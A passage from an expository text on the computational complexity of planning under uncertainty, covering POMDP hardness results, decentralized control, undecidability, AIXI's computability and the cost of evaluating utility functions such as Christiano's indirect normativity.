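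"Most likely" refers to an unproved assumption, which *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* gives as PSPACE ≠ Σ₂ᵖ. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a short string A such that, for every short string B, a quick check succeeds?" One example is whether some circuit with at most 50 gates gives the same output as a given larger circuit on every input. These questions have one "there is" followed by one "for every", while PSPACE allows any number of alternations between the two. Theorists expect the extra alternations to make the hardest problems in PSPACE harder than those in Σ₂ᵖ. The assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ PSPACE, since P = PSPACE would make PSPACE and Σ₂ᵖ equal.

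The proof uses the POMDP built from a quantified formula. Suppose a good enough file always existed. Then the formula would be true exactly when there is a file such that, for every sequence of coin flips, an agent using the file makes all the clauses true. For any given file and sequence of flips, one can check this quickly by running the agent. Whether the formula is true could then be expressed with one "there is" followed by one "for every", which would put a PSPACE-complete problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

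The theorem depends on the limit on the file's length. A lookup table with an entry for every history would let the agent act at once, but it would be as large as a full policy tree. A trained neural network is a much shorter file, and the theorem applies to it however long the training took. For some problems, no short file describes an optimal policy, so more computing power would not help to find one.

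In the same paper, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi extended the result to nearly optimal policies. They asked whether every POMDP with rewards between 0 and 1 has a policy that comes within a fixed ε of the best total reward and has a description of length at most 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, which can be somewhat longer than polynomial. If so, the *exponential hierarchy*, a sequence of classes that allow exponential time and more and more alternations, would collapse to its second level. Few theorists expect that collapse, but nobody has ruled it out. The argument uses the fact that someone given a description can test the policy by running it many times and averaging the rewards.

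### Settling for good enough

Most people would accept a policy that is good enough, say one with a 90% chance of success. Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. Deciding whether such a policy exists is still PSPACE-hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved this for a threshold of certain success, and a small change to the process extends their result to 90%. If the process fails at the outset 10% of the time and otherwise runs as before, a policy with a 90% chance of success exists exactly when the original process had a policy certain to succeed. The same argument works for any other fixed threshold above zero.

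If no rewards are negative, a fast algorithm can tell whether the agent can achieve an expected total reward above zero, because it only has to look for a sequence of actions and possible outcomes that leads to a reward. A threshold is also easy to meet if someone already has a policy that meets it, but then the planner contributes nothing.

A more relaxed satisficer would also accept a policy that falls slightly short of the threshold. The 1987 proof does not rule out an efficient way to find such a policy. With 300 clauses and 50 coin flips, an agent facing a false statement might still succeed in all but about 3 in 10^18 runs, and a planner with a tolerance of 1% could ignore that shortfall. Later proofs made the gap between the success rates for true and false statements much wider. The table lists Lusena and colleagues' main results for problems with a deadline. A "fixed fraction" can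 be any fraction above zero, even 1%.

| What the agent sees | What its policy can depend on | What no fast algorithm can guarantee | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals about the state | The latest signal only | A policy with a fixed fraction of the best value | If P = NP |
| Signals about the state | The latest signal only | A policy at least as good as the average policy | If P = NP |
| Signals about the state | The latest signal and the time | A policy with a fixed fraction of the best value | If P = NP |
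| Signals about the state | The whole history | An estimate of the best value, correct to within a fixed fraction | If P = PSPACE |
| Nothing | The time | A policy with a fixed fraction of the best value | If P = NP |
| The full state, in a world described by rules | The present state | A policy within a constant k of the best value | None |

The simplest of these proofs is for an agent that sees nothing. As before, the process picks a hidden clause at random, and the agent then sets every variable. If no setting makes the formula true, the agent fails with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies together and give a reward of 1 only if the agent succeeds in all of them. If some setting makes the formula true, the agent can use it in every copy and be certain of the reward. Otherwise its chance of the reward is at most (1 − 1/m)^(m²),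 which is less than e^(−m). With 10 clauses, the chance is either 1 or at most about 1 in 38,000.

Even when certain success is possible, finding a policy with at least a 1% chance of success is at least as hard as solving SAT. Every utility is 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't rely on the enormous rewards that weakened the approximation result for succinct MDPs. Finding a policy even within 0.1 of the best is therefore NP-hard.

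For an agent that remembers its observations, chaining is not enough, because a wrong statement may cause a failure only once in 10^17 runs. Lusena and colleagues instead start from Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE, which shows how to turn any PSPACE problem into a game against chance that a player can win either almost always or almost never. The agent and coin flips alternately set the variables, and the process then goes through every clause of the formula in turn.

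The process cannot store all the settings, since 100 variables have 2^100 possible settings and each would need its own states in the table. The agent therefore has to give each variable's value again, and it might call x true in one clause and false in the next. To guard against this, the process secretly picks one variable at random before the game and stores its value. If the agent contradicts that value, it gets no more rewards in this round or any later one.

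Over many rounds, lying gains the agent very little. With 100 variables and 100,000 rounds, the numbers can be such that the best policy earns more than 99,200 if the answer to the original problem is yes, and less than 1,000 if it is no. An estimate that never exceeded the true value and never fell below 1% of it would be accurate enough to tell whether the answer is yes or no.

This last theorem concerns estimates of the best value because a policy that depends on the whole history is usually too long for a fast algorithm to print. A program could avoid printing the policy by quickly choosing one action at a time, but it very likely couldn't always come close to the best value. If it did, averaging its rewards over many simulated runs would estimate that value, giving a fast randomized method for every problem in PSPACE, which theorists also consider very unlikely.

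The result about average policies is surprising, because choosing a policy at random gives the average value in expectation. The proof uses a POMDP in which the agent must give a value for each variable in each clause. The agent sees only the variable's name and has no memory, so it always gives the same value for the same variable. It gets a reward of 1 if its values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. If the formula can be true, the average over all policies is above 0, so a policy at least as good as the average must score 1, and finding one would solve SAT.

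Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to guarantee both speed and quality. They add that fast algorithms, including some available at the time, may still do well on many problems. They also suggest that testing an approximation method on examples may be the best way to judge it.

The hard cases may also be atypical. Golowich and colleagues note that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, which proves only NP-hardness, the agent learns nothing about the hidden state. Most sensors reveal something, and when every observation is informative enough, faster methods with proven bounds exist. But a planner for the whole world could not count on observations being that informative, because people and machines encrypt or otherwise hide some of the facts that matter.

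### Agents that cannot share what they see

A system that acted on the whole world would probably do so through many machines in different places. If these machines could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they would amount to a single agent. Otherwise, planning is harder still, even when they all have the same goal. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether a team of two or more agents can reach a given expected reward by a short deadline is NEXP-complete. Their examples include football-playing robots and the controllers of a power grid.

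The method that needed only polynomial memory for one agent does not work for a team. A single agent can work out its best action after one history without deciding what it would have done after a different one. In a team, each agent must act without seeing the others' observations, so its best action depends on what the others would do after every history they might have had. The agents' choices after different histories are therefore linked, and the planner has to consider the whole joint policy at once. An algorithm can check a proposed joint policy in exponential time, which places the problem in NEXP.

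Bernstein and colleagues prove that it is also NEXP-hard by using a tiling puzzle instead of a logical formula. The puzzle specifies a square board, some types of tile, rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and a type that must go in one corner. Because the board's width is written in binary, a short description can specify an enormous board, and deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete.

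The corresponding planning problem resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Each agent receives a random square and must name the tile there, without knowing which square the other got. They are penalized if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are adjacent and the tiles they name aren't allowed next to each other. The agents can avoid every penalty by agreeing beforehand on a valid tiling, if one exists. Otherwise, every joint policy gives wrong answers for some pair of squares, so its expected reward is negative.

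As in the proof by Lusena and colleagues, the process has too few states to store the squares it asked about. After the agents have named their tiles, they must repeat their squares' coordinates one binary digit at a time, and the process uses a small automaton to determine whether the squares are the same or adjacent. To discourage lying, it stores one digit of each agent's coordinates and penalizes a wrong answer. An agent never knows which of its own digits is being checked. For a board about a million squares wide, the exchange takes 84 steps, but the agents' policies must specify a tile for each of about 10^12 squares.

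The result holds even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the exact state. If the agents could pool their observations, the problem would be an ordinary MDP written out as a table, which a planner can solve in polynomial time, so all of the extra difficulty comes from their inability to pool them. Because the team problem is NEXP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. If EXP and NEXP differ, as theorists believe, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

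This proof alone does not rule out a fast method for finding a nearly optimal joint policy. The agents would almost never be penalized for a tiling with a single mistake on a board of 10^12 squares, because the process would have to pick exactly the squares that reveal it.

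## Planning without a deadline or without known laws

Given enough time, a computer could solve any planning problem with a deadline by checking every possible history. Without a deadline, the histories never end, so a computer can't check them all. Linear programming can still find the best policy for a table of states in polynomial time if the agent sees the full state, but the problem can become undecidable if part of the state is hidden.

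In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. Their longer paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), extends the result to several other kinds of goal. It also answers a question about infinite-horizon POMDPs that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left open in 1987.

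### Plans as strings of symbols

The proof concerns an agent that observes nothing, so its plan is just a list of actions. The process it acts on is then a *probabilistic finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string of symbols from left to right. For each symbol, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Some states are marked as accepting, and the machine accepts a string with whatever probability it has of ending in one of them. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, states the central problem as a question about multiplying matrices. Is there any sequence of symbols for which

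b · M₁ · M₂ · … · Mₘ · f > λ ?

Here b lists the probabilities of the starting states, Mᵢ is the table for the i-th symbol, f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for every other, and λ is the threshold. For a planner, the symbols are actions, the string is a plan, and the accepting states are those that satisfy the formal goal. The length m has no limit.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that this problem is undecidable. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton found an unrelated proof in 1989 that is easier to follow and also rules out approximation.

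### How a plan can encode a computation

Condon and Lipton start from *two-counter machines*. Each has a short program and two counters, which hold whole numbers that the program can raise by 1, lower by 1 or compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed that these machines can carry out any computation, though very slowly. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it ever stops.

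A plan can record a run of the machine by repeating an action once for each unit on a counter, so a count of 3 becomes three actions in a row. A transcript is the record of a complete run, ending when the machine stops. The agent can submit a false transcript, so the process has to check that each step follows from the one before. Most of this checking is easy, but comparing two long counts is difficult because they can outgrow any fixed memory.

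Random spot checks get around this. Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, describes the trick, which he and Condon adapted from Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the plan contains n copies of action a and then m copies of action b, and the process must check that n equals m. In a slightly simplified version, it picks one of two tests at random:

- Flip one coin for every a and every b. If all of them land heads, record "same".
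- Pick either the a's or the b's at random and flip two coins for each. If all of them land heads, record "different".

Usually some coin lands tails and the process records nothing. The probabilities of the two records are

P(same) = ½ · 2^−(n+m)

P(different) = ¼ · (2^−2n + 2^−2m)

The two probabilities are equal when n and m are equal. With n = m = 3, each is 1/128. With n = 3 and m = 5, the probability of "same" is 1/512 and that of "different" is 17/4096, about twice as large. To widen this gap, the process also checks whether n and m leave the same remainder when divided by 20, which takes little memory. Unequal numbers that pass this check differ by at least 20, which makes "different" more than 500,000 times as likely as "same".

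To check a whole transcript, the process tests every pair of counts that should match, with new coins for each pair. It records the verdict "correct" if every test gives "same", and "incorrect" if every test gives "different". The two verdicts are equally likely for a true transcript, but "incorrect" is at least 500,000 times as likely as "correct" if the transcript contains any error.

The agent submits one transcript after another until the process has recorded ten verdicts, and it succeeds if at least one of them is "correct". If the machine stops, the agent can repeat the true transcript until ten verdicts have almost certainly been recorded. It then fails only if all ten are "incorrect", which has probability 1/1024. If the machine never stops, every transcript contains an error, and no plan has more than about a 0.002% chance of success. An algorithm that could tell these two cases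 apart would decide whether the machine stops, so no such algorithm exists.

Condon and Lipton stated their result with a smaller gap. No algorithm can distinguish problems in which some plan succeeds with probability above 2/3 from problems in which every plan succeeds with probability below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. Rote notes that the gap can be widened to 1 − ε against ε for any small ε. An algorithm that always estimated the best achievable probability of success as 1/2 would never be wrong by more than 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

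An algorithm can still search for a good plan by trying all plans in order of length. It will eventually find one that clears the threshold, if one exists. Otherwise it will search forever, because it can never establish that no such plan exists. No formula can limit how long the plan might have to be, because that limit would act as a deadline and make the problem decidable.

These worlds can be tiny. Rote shows that two actions are enough for undecidability, even when every probability is 0, ½ or 1. In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), he constructs a single automaton with 7 states and 5 symbols for which the threshold question is undecidable when only the starting probabilities vary. Even perfect knowledge of that world's laws therefore provides no general method for answering the question.

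The problem is decidable for real agents because their memory is limited. An agent with 10 bits of memory, two actions and two observations can follow one of 2^21,504 deterministic programs, a number with 6,474 digits. An algorithm could in principle compute the success probability of each program and choose the best. But the result would not show how much better an agent with 20 bits could do, and no algorithm can compute in general how much memory is enough.

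### Discounting

Madani and colleagues proved the threshold question undecidable for several criteria, including total reward with or without a discount factor, long-run average reward, and the probability of avoiding certain states. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the results also apply to approximation, but the 2003 paper limits that claim to goals without discounting.

With discounting, a planner can ignore everything after some step and calculate how much it might lose. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, all the rewards after the first n steps together are worth at most

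γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + … = γⁿ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the total reward can be at most 100, and the steps after the first 459 can add less than 1 to it. A planner that looks 459 steps ahead therefore loses less than 1% of the largest possible total. At γ = 0.999, the total can reach 1,000, and keeping the error to at most 1 requires looking 6,905 steps ahead. Limiting the planner to a fixed number of steps gives the problem a deadline, which makes it decidable but still PSPACE-hard. With two possible observations per step, a policy tree for 459 steps has about 10^138 nodes.

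The exact threshold question stays undecidable because the best value may equal the threshold. Suppose a designer wants to know whether any policy earns more than 50. If the best value is exactly 50, calculations that narrow it down to 50 ± 1, then 50 ± 0.1, then 50 ± 0.01 will never settle the question. This undecidability hardly matters in practice, since few people would mind losing a millionth of the achievable reward. The main obstacle for discounted goals is running time. Practical solvers called point-based methods also depend on discounting for their guarantees.

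Discounting changes the goal, however. If a step is one day and γ is 0.999, an event 6,905 days (about 19 years) away counts for a thousandth of the same event today. A designer who cares about later generations as much as the present one cannot use discounting without giving up part of her goal. She could instead set a deadline in the very distant future, which would make the problem decidable in principle, but there would be far too many histories for any computer to search.

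### Reaching good states and avoiding bad ones

Without discounting, what an algorithm can compute depends on whether the goal is to reach certain states or to avoid them. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that approximates, to any desired precision, the best probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever in every finite POMDP. The Condon–Lipton gap rules out any such algorithm for the best probability of eventually reaching a set of good states.

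The difference comes from how small probabilities add up. For an avoidance goal, the best chance of staying safe for n steps is an upper bound on the best chance of staying safe forever, and it falls towards that value as n grows. A lower bound comes from sets of states from which some policy is certain to stay safe. An algorithm can find all of these sets, because whether safety is certain depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable they are.

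Suppose the states the agent considers reasonably likely do not form such a set. Whatever the agent does, the probability that it has reached a bad state must rise by at least some fixed amount within a fixed number of steps. That probability cannot exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times. In the long run, either the agent has failed or nearly all the remaining probability lies on states it can keep safe, and the two bounds meet.

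When the goal is to reach a certain state, the agent can keep trying for as long as it likes, so even small chances of success add up. In the proof with the two-counter machine, almost every transcript yields no verdict, but the agent still succeeds with enough repetitions. A planner that has not found a successful plan after a billion steps therefore cannot conclude that none exists.

| Formal goal | Is the best value above a given threshold? | Can an algorithm approximate the best value? |
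|---|---|---|
| Total reward by a deadline | Decidable | Yes |
| Discounted total reward | Undecidable | Yes |
| Avoiding bad states forever | Undecidable | Yes |
| Eventually reaching a good state | Undecidable | No |
| Average reward over the long run | Undecidable | No |

"Humanity never goes extinct" is an avoidance goal, and "someone eventually finds a cure for every disease" is a reaching goal. More generally, if the laws are known and utility is bounded, a planner can approximate the best value whenever it can calculate a limit on how much events after step n could change the utility, and that limit shrinks to zero as n grows. Discounted goals satisfy this condition, but a goal of raising average welfare over an endless future does not. A definition of a good world would probably require more than avoiding disasters, so a planner may be unable to approximate its best value.

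It is sometimes easier to decide whether success can be guaranteed with probability 1 than whether its probability can be brought arbitrarily close to 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first problem is EXP-complete, and thus decidable, when the goal is to reach a good state, but the second is undecidable. For goals of the form "from some point on, no bad state occurs again", *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) notes that even the first problem is undecidable.

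### Worlds where uncertainty cannot build up

The spot checks in Condon and Lipton's proof work because the process flips coins and never reveals the results, so the agent remains permanently unsure of the state. Several recent papers look for types of POMDP in which this cannot happen.

One type is the *revealing* POMDP. In the version that Asadi and colleagues study, every time the state changes, the agent has some chance of learning exactly what the new state is. When it does, its belief state shrinks to one of finitely many known states, and its earlier history stops mattering. They prove that an algorithm can approximate in exponential time the best probability of reaching a good state. The same holds for a broad class of goals about what happens infinitely often.

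Belly and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, under which the agent is sure to work out the exact state again and again, but at unpredictable times. Systems that occasionally reset in a way the agent can see satisfy this condition. The waits between these revelations can be very long. In one example, no revelation can occur for more than a million steps in a world with only 22 states. Belly and colleagues expect revelations to be common in practice but leave that for others to investigate.

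In *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) identify another type, the *posterior-deterministic* POMDP, in which the current state, the action and the resulting observation together determine the next state. The number of states the agent considers possible therefore never grows, so once it learns the state, it always knows it. The doctor who must choose between two drugs for an unknown illness faces such a problem, provided the illness does not change. So does an agent that sees everything around it but does not know which of several sets of laws governs the world.

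Their algorithm builds a tree of the belief states the agent could reach, and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success. The difficulty is that an agent may wait indefinitely while it gathers information. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that when it does, either its observations let it tell the remaining possibilities apart with growing confidence, or it can reach only finitely many belief states. The algorithm can handle both cases, so the bounds eventually come arbitrarily close together.

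Everyday situations can fail both conditions. If someone shuffles a deck of cards face down, an agent that knew the order no longer does, so the problem is not posterior-deterministic. If nobody ever turns the cards over, the problem is not revealing either. A planner for the whole world would have to show that such permanently hidden facts make little difference to the formal goal.

### Planning without knowing the laws

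Everything up to this point assumes that the planner has a correct world model. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a definition of an agent that starts without one. It considers every environment that a computer program can describe, in a sense explained below, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Write a for a sequence of actions and e for the sequence of observations and rewards that follows. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average

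ξ(e | a) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(e | a)

where ν runs over the environments and w_ν is roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of ν's shortest program, in bits. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer than another's thus gets about a thousandth of the weight. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later. This is the same backward calculation that solves a known MDP, applied to histories instead of states.

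Such a prior, which comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, is attractive because a predictor that uses it learns fast. If a predictor that knows the true laws makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a number of the order of √E, as Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

However, nobody can compute ξ. The probability of a history is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. A program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps may be about to print the right continuation, or it may run forever, and no algorithm can always tell which. Running all the programs side by side gives a total that rises towards the true probability, but one can never tell how much is missing. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called *lower semicomputable*, and AIXI's environments are the ones whose probabilities have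 this property.

AIXI is not computable either, and Leike and Hutter give a short proof. Suppose a program computed AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program to predict each action, and give no reward as long as the agent does what the program predicts. After the first deviation, it would give a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some weight w above zero. AIXI always does what the program predicts, so it receives no reward, and its estimate of its future reward eventually drops below w. But by its own calculation, deviating would be worth at least w, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

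### How far from computable AIXI is

Undecidable problems differ in difficulty, and logicians rank them by the form of the statements needed to express them. "This program stops" means that, for some number n, the program stops within n steps. "This program stops on every input" means that for every input there is such an n. The second problem is harder, because an oracle that answered every question of the first kind would still not be enough to solve it.

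Leike and Hutter argue that a useful ideal for an agent must at least be *limit computable*, meaning that some algorithm produces guesses that converge to the right answer, though nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. Ordinary computers cannot approach anything harder. The table shows where several infinite-horizon agents with discounting fall relative to this limit.

| Agent | Optimal policy | Nearly optimal policy |
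|---|---|---|
| Knows the laws of its environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI as first defined | Not limit computable in general | Not limit computable in general |
| AIXI with a revised definition of value | Not computable, at most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

("In general" is there because the result depends on the programming language that AIXI uses to measure description length. Leike and Hutter prove it for particular choices.)

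The first row applies the discount cutoff in a more general setting. An optimal policy is harder to compute than a nearly optimal one because two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would then be optimal, but an algorithm that compares increasingly accurate estimates of the two values can never confirm that they are equal.

The original definition also mishandles environments that may end, because it counts rewards only in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another brings a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. An agent that follows the original definition takes the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and makes the nearly optimal agent limit computable.

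A limit-computable method falls well short of a usable program, because an agent has to act at some point and the method gives it no bound on how bad its current guess might be. If the environment is known, the planner can calculate in advance how far ahead it must look to keep the error below a given level.

### A version with limits on time and length

Hutter had already proposed a computable variant, AIXItl, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) describes in full. It uses only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its future reward.

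1. Before acting, AIXItl goes through every string up to a certain length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its expected reward.
2. It discards the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. At each step it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each, and treats any that fail to finish as having estimated zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, observes the result and repeats the third step.

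The proofs are necessary because a program could otherwise win every comparison by promising an enormous reward.

Choosing each action takes time of the order of t · 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are about 10^30 programs to run. If t is a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action. Each extra bit in l doubles the time. The search for proofs takes additional time, which Hutter expects to be even longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

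In return, AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof, and it is a true lower bound on the expected reward, under ξ, of the program that made it. But nothing limits how far this bound lies below the best achievable value. Hutter also points out that a program may choose excellent actions but be unable to justify them with a high estimate in time, in which case AIXItl would pass it over. The winning program can also change from one step to the next, so one program may have to continue a strategy that another started.

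Both AIXI and AIXItl maximize a reward signal, but a formal goal may concern things the agent never observes. The agent can evaluate a utility function for such a goal only if its hypotheses describe the unobserved parts of the world as well as predict observations and rewards.

### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI is also separate from its environment. It sends actions and receives observations, but nothing in the environment can affect how it computes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who could in principle hold the entire game in mind. A real agent is part of the world it acts on, so it must be smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate model of every detail.

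Even with a short list of physical laws, the agent would need the present state to predict what happens, and its memory is only a small part of that state. It would also have to predict its own computations. AIXI cannot do this, because all its hypotheses are lower semicomputable and AIXI itself is not. Similarly, the programs AIXItl compares run for at most t steps, while AIXItl needs about 2^l times as many, so none of them could simulate it by running it.

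As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the true world is then not among the agent's hypotheses, so several guarantees no longer apply. The proof that AIXI learns to predict well, for example, assumes that the true environment has a weight above zero, because evidence cannot raise a weight of zero. The agent may still do well with a simplified model, but only to the extent that the model's errors don't matter for the formal goal.

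An agent that is part of the world also has trouble comparing its own actions. Computing expected utility takes P(w | π) for every policy π, including those the agent will not follow. If the agent can work out from its own program what it will do, every other action has probability zero, and conditioning on such an action requires dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the trouble with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about what each action leads to, and takes the $5 if it can prove the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Finding a proof would make this statement true, because the agent would take the $5 and not the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can prove that a proof would make the statement true, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore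 prove the statement itself. With enough time it finds the proof and takes the $5.

The outcome in this example depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs, and some versions take the $10. A more general remedy is to make the agent try every action with some small probability, so that it learns what each one leads to. That works for an agent that faces similar choices many times, but not for one whose action changes the whole world and cannot be repeated.

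## The cost of evaluating the utility function

Suppose the planner knows the laws of the world and has already chosen a policy π. Working out how good that policy is still requires computing its expected utility, Σ_w P(w | π) · U(w), over every possible course of the world w. There may be too many courses to add up, even if the utility of each is quick to compute. For some proposed formal goals, nobody could compute the utility of even one course.

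### The expected utility of one policy

In the sand-castle problem, suppose the agent plans to dig up to three times, stopping as soon as there is a moat, and then build once. Each dig works half the time, so the agent gets a moat with probability 7/8. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without, so the plan succeeds with probability 7/8 · 1/2 + 1/8 · 1/4 = 15/32. This sum is easy to compute because the plan can unfold in only a few ways. But each uncertain step can double the number of ways, so a plan with 100 such steps may unfold in 2^100 ways.

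Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that no way of adding up the possible courses of events is likely to be fast in general. In a world described by rules, evaluating such a plan is complete for a class called PP, or probabilistic polynomial time. A problem in PP is to decide whether a fast program that flips coins would answer yes on more than half of all possible sequences of flips. The standard example is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the settings of a formula's variables make it true. For "x or y" the answer is yes, since three of the four settings do.

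Goldsmith and colleagues turn any formula into a planning problem with a single action, which the agent takes twice. The first time, the action sets every variable at random. The second time, it leads to the goal if those values make the formula true and to a dead end if they make it false. The plan therefore succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when more than half of the possible settings make the formula true.

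PP contains NP. One can test whether a formula F can be true by adding a new variable z and asking the MAJSAT question about "z or F". Every setting in which z is true satisfies the new formula, and these make up exactly half of all settings. More than half therefore satisfy it if and only if some setting makes F true. PP lies within PSPACE, because an algorithm can try one sequence of flips after another and keep a count.

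A planner who also has to find the policy faces a problem in a larger class, NP^PP, which contains the problems where an algorithm can quickly check a proposed solution if it gets instant answers to PP questions. Littman and colleagues introduced a simple example called E-MAJSAT, in which someone sets some of a formula's variables and coin flips set the rest. The problem is to decide whether any choice of settings makes the formula true for more than half of the possible coin results. A planner likewise chooses a policy, and chance determines the rest.

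The table gives the results for a world described by rules. In the first three rows, the policy must be short enough to write down.

| Form of the policy | Evaluating a given policy | Deciding whether a good enough one exists |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of actions | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| A plan that branches but has no loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| A plan with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
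| Any policy, with a short deadline | May be too long to write down | PSPACE-complete |
| Any policy, with no short deadline | May be too long to write down | EXP-complete |

The second row also covers policies written as logic circuits, as long as they run for a limited number of steps, so it applies to a neural network of moderate size. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* reports the same two classes for POMDPs with a deadline. Considering only small policies makes planning somewhat easier, because the planner can write down a candidate and evaluate it, but the planner may miss a better policy that is too long to write.

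### Estimating the answer by sampling

PP-hardness concerns the exact side of a threshold on which a probability falls. A rough estimate is much easier to get. The planner can simulate the policy n times in the world model and average the resulting utilities. If every utility lies between 0 and 1, a theorem called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is wrong by more than ε:

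P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 40 / (2 · 0.01²), or about 18,400.

Neither the number of states nor the horizon appears in this formula, so a world with 2^100 states needs no more samples than the sand castle. But each sample requires simulating one course of the world and evaluating U once. If this takes a microsecond per sample, the whole estimate takes about a fiftieth of a second. If it takes an hour, one computer needs over two years, although 18,400 computers working in parallel could finish in an hour. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples.

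Sampling does not solve MAJSAT, because the fraction of settings that make a formula true can be extremely close to one half. With 100 variables, the formula may be true in exactly half of the settings or in one more than half. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of 10^60 samples, far more than the total of about 10^30 settings.

Few planners would care about such a small difference in probability, but they may care about a rare disaster. If a policy causes a disaster with probability one in a billion, the chance that n simulated runs contain none is about e^(−n/10⁹). To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in a billion, a designer needs about 3 billion runs without a disaster. At an hour each, these would take one computer about 340,000 years. The chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion disaster at least once in 18,400 runs is about 1 in 54,000.

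A rare disaster can dominate the expected utility if the formal goal assigns it a low enough utility. Suppose ordinary outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1 and the disaster has a utility of minus 10 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of disaster then lowers the expected utility by 10, but a typical set of 18,400 samples contains no disasters, so the estimate misses this effect. If engineers know what causes the disaster, they can get a better estimate by simulating mostly runs in which those causes occur, then correcting for how rare the causes are. This doesn't help with causes that nobody has thought of.

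Comparing policies requires many more evaluations of U. With 2 actions, 2 observations and a horizon of five steps, there are 2^31 policies. To have 95% confidence that all the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, the designer needs about 126,000 samples for each policy. That is only about seven times as many as she would need to estimate one policy alone, but she has to sample every policy, so she needs about 3 · 10^14 evaluations of U altogether.

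### Christiano's simulated person

A sample takes little computation only if U takes little computation to evaluate, and some researchers have deliberately proposed utility functions that no computer could evaluate. For example, Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, presented what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through a process that would discover it.

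Christiano's process uses a mathematical description of one person's brain and an imaginary computer with unlimited time and memory. The simulated person has full use of this computer. She can make herself a pleasant place to live, simulate colleagues, and spend as long as she likes working out what is good. She then outputs the utility, which may be a single number that the machine in the real world tries to maximize. The number can depend on what the machine does, because the people in the simulation can simulate the machine too.

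The definition requires an enormous amount of computation in three places:

- **Finding the brain.** If nobody can write down the description directly, the definition can select it by a brute-force search for a model that reproduces a set of brain scans. The number of candidate models grows exponentially with their length.
- **Running the deliberation.** The person and her colleagues may think for centuries of simulated time.
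- **Running whatever they ask for.** If someone in the simulation starts a calculation that takes 2^1000 steps, the utility may depend on its result.

The third cost has no limit, and the calculation might never end. If the person accidentally started a program that ran forever, the utility would be undefined. Christiano suggested that the computer could at first stop any program that ran for more than, say, a million years. But he wanted the person to be able to run longer programs eventually, and there is no general way to tell which of those will finish.

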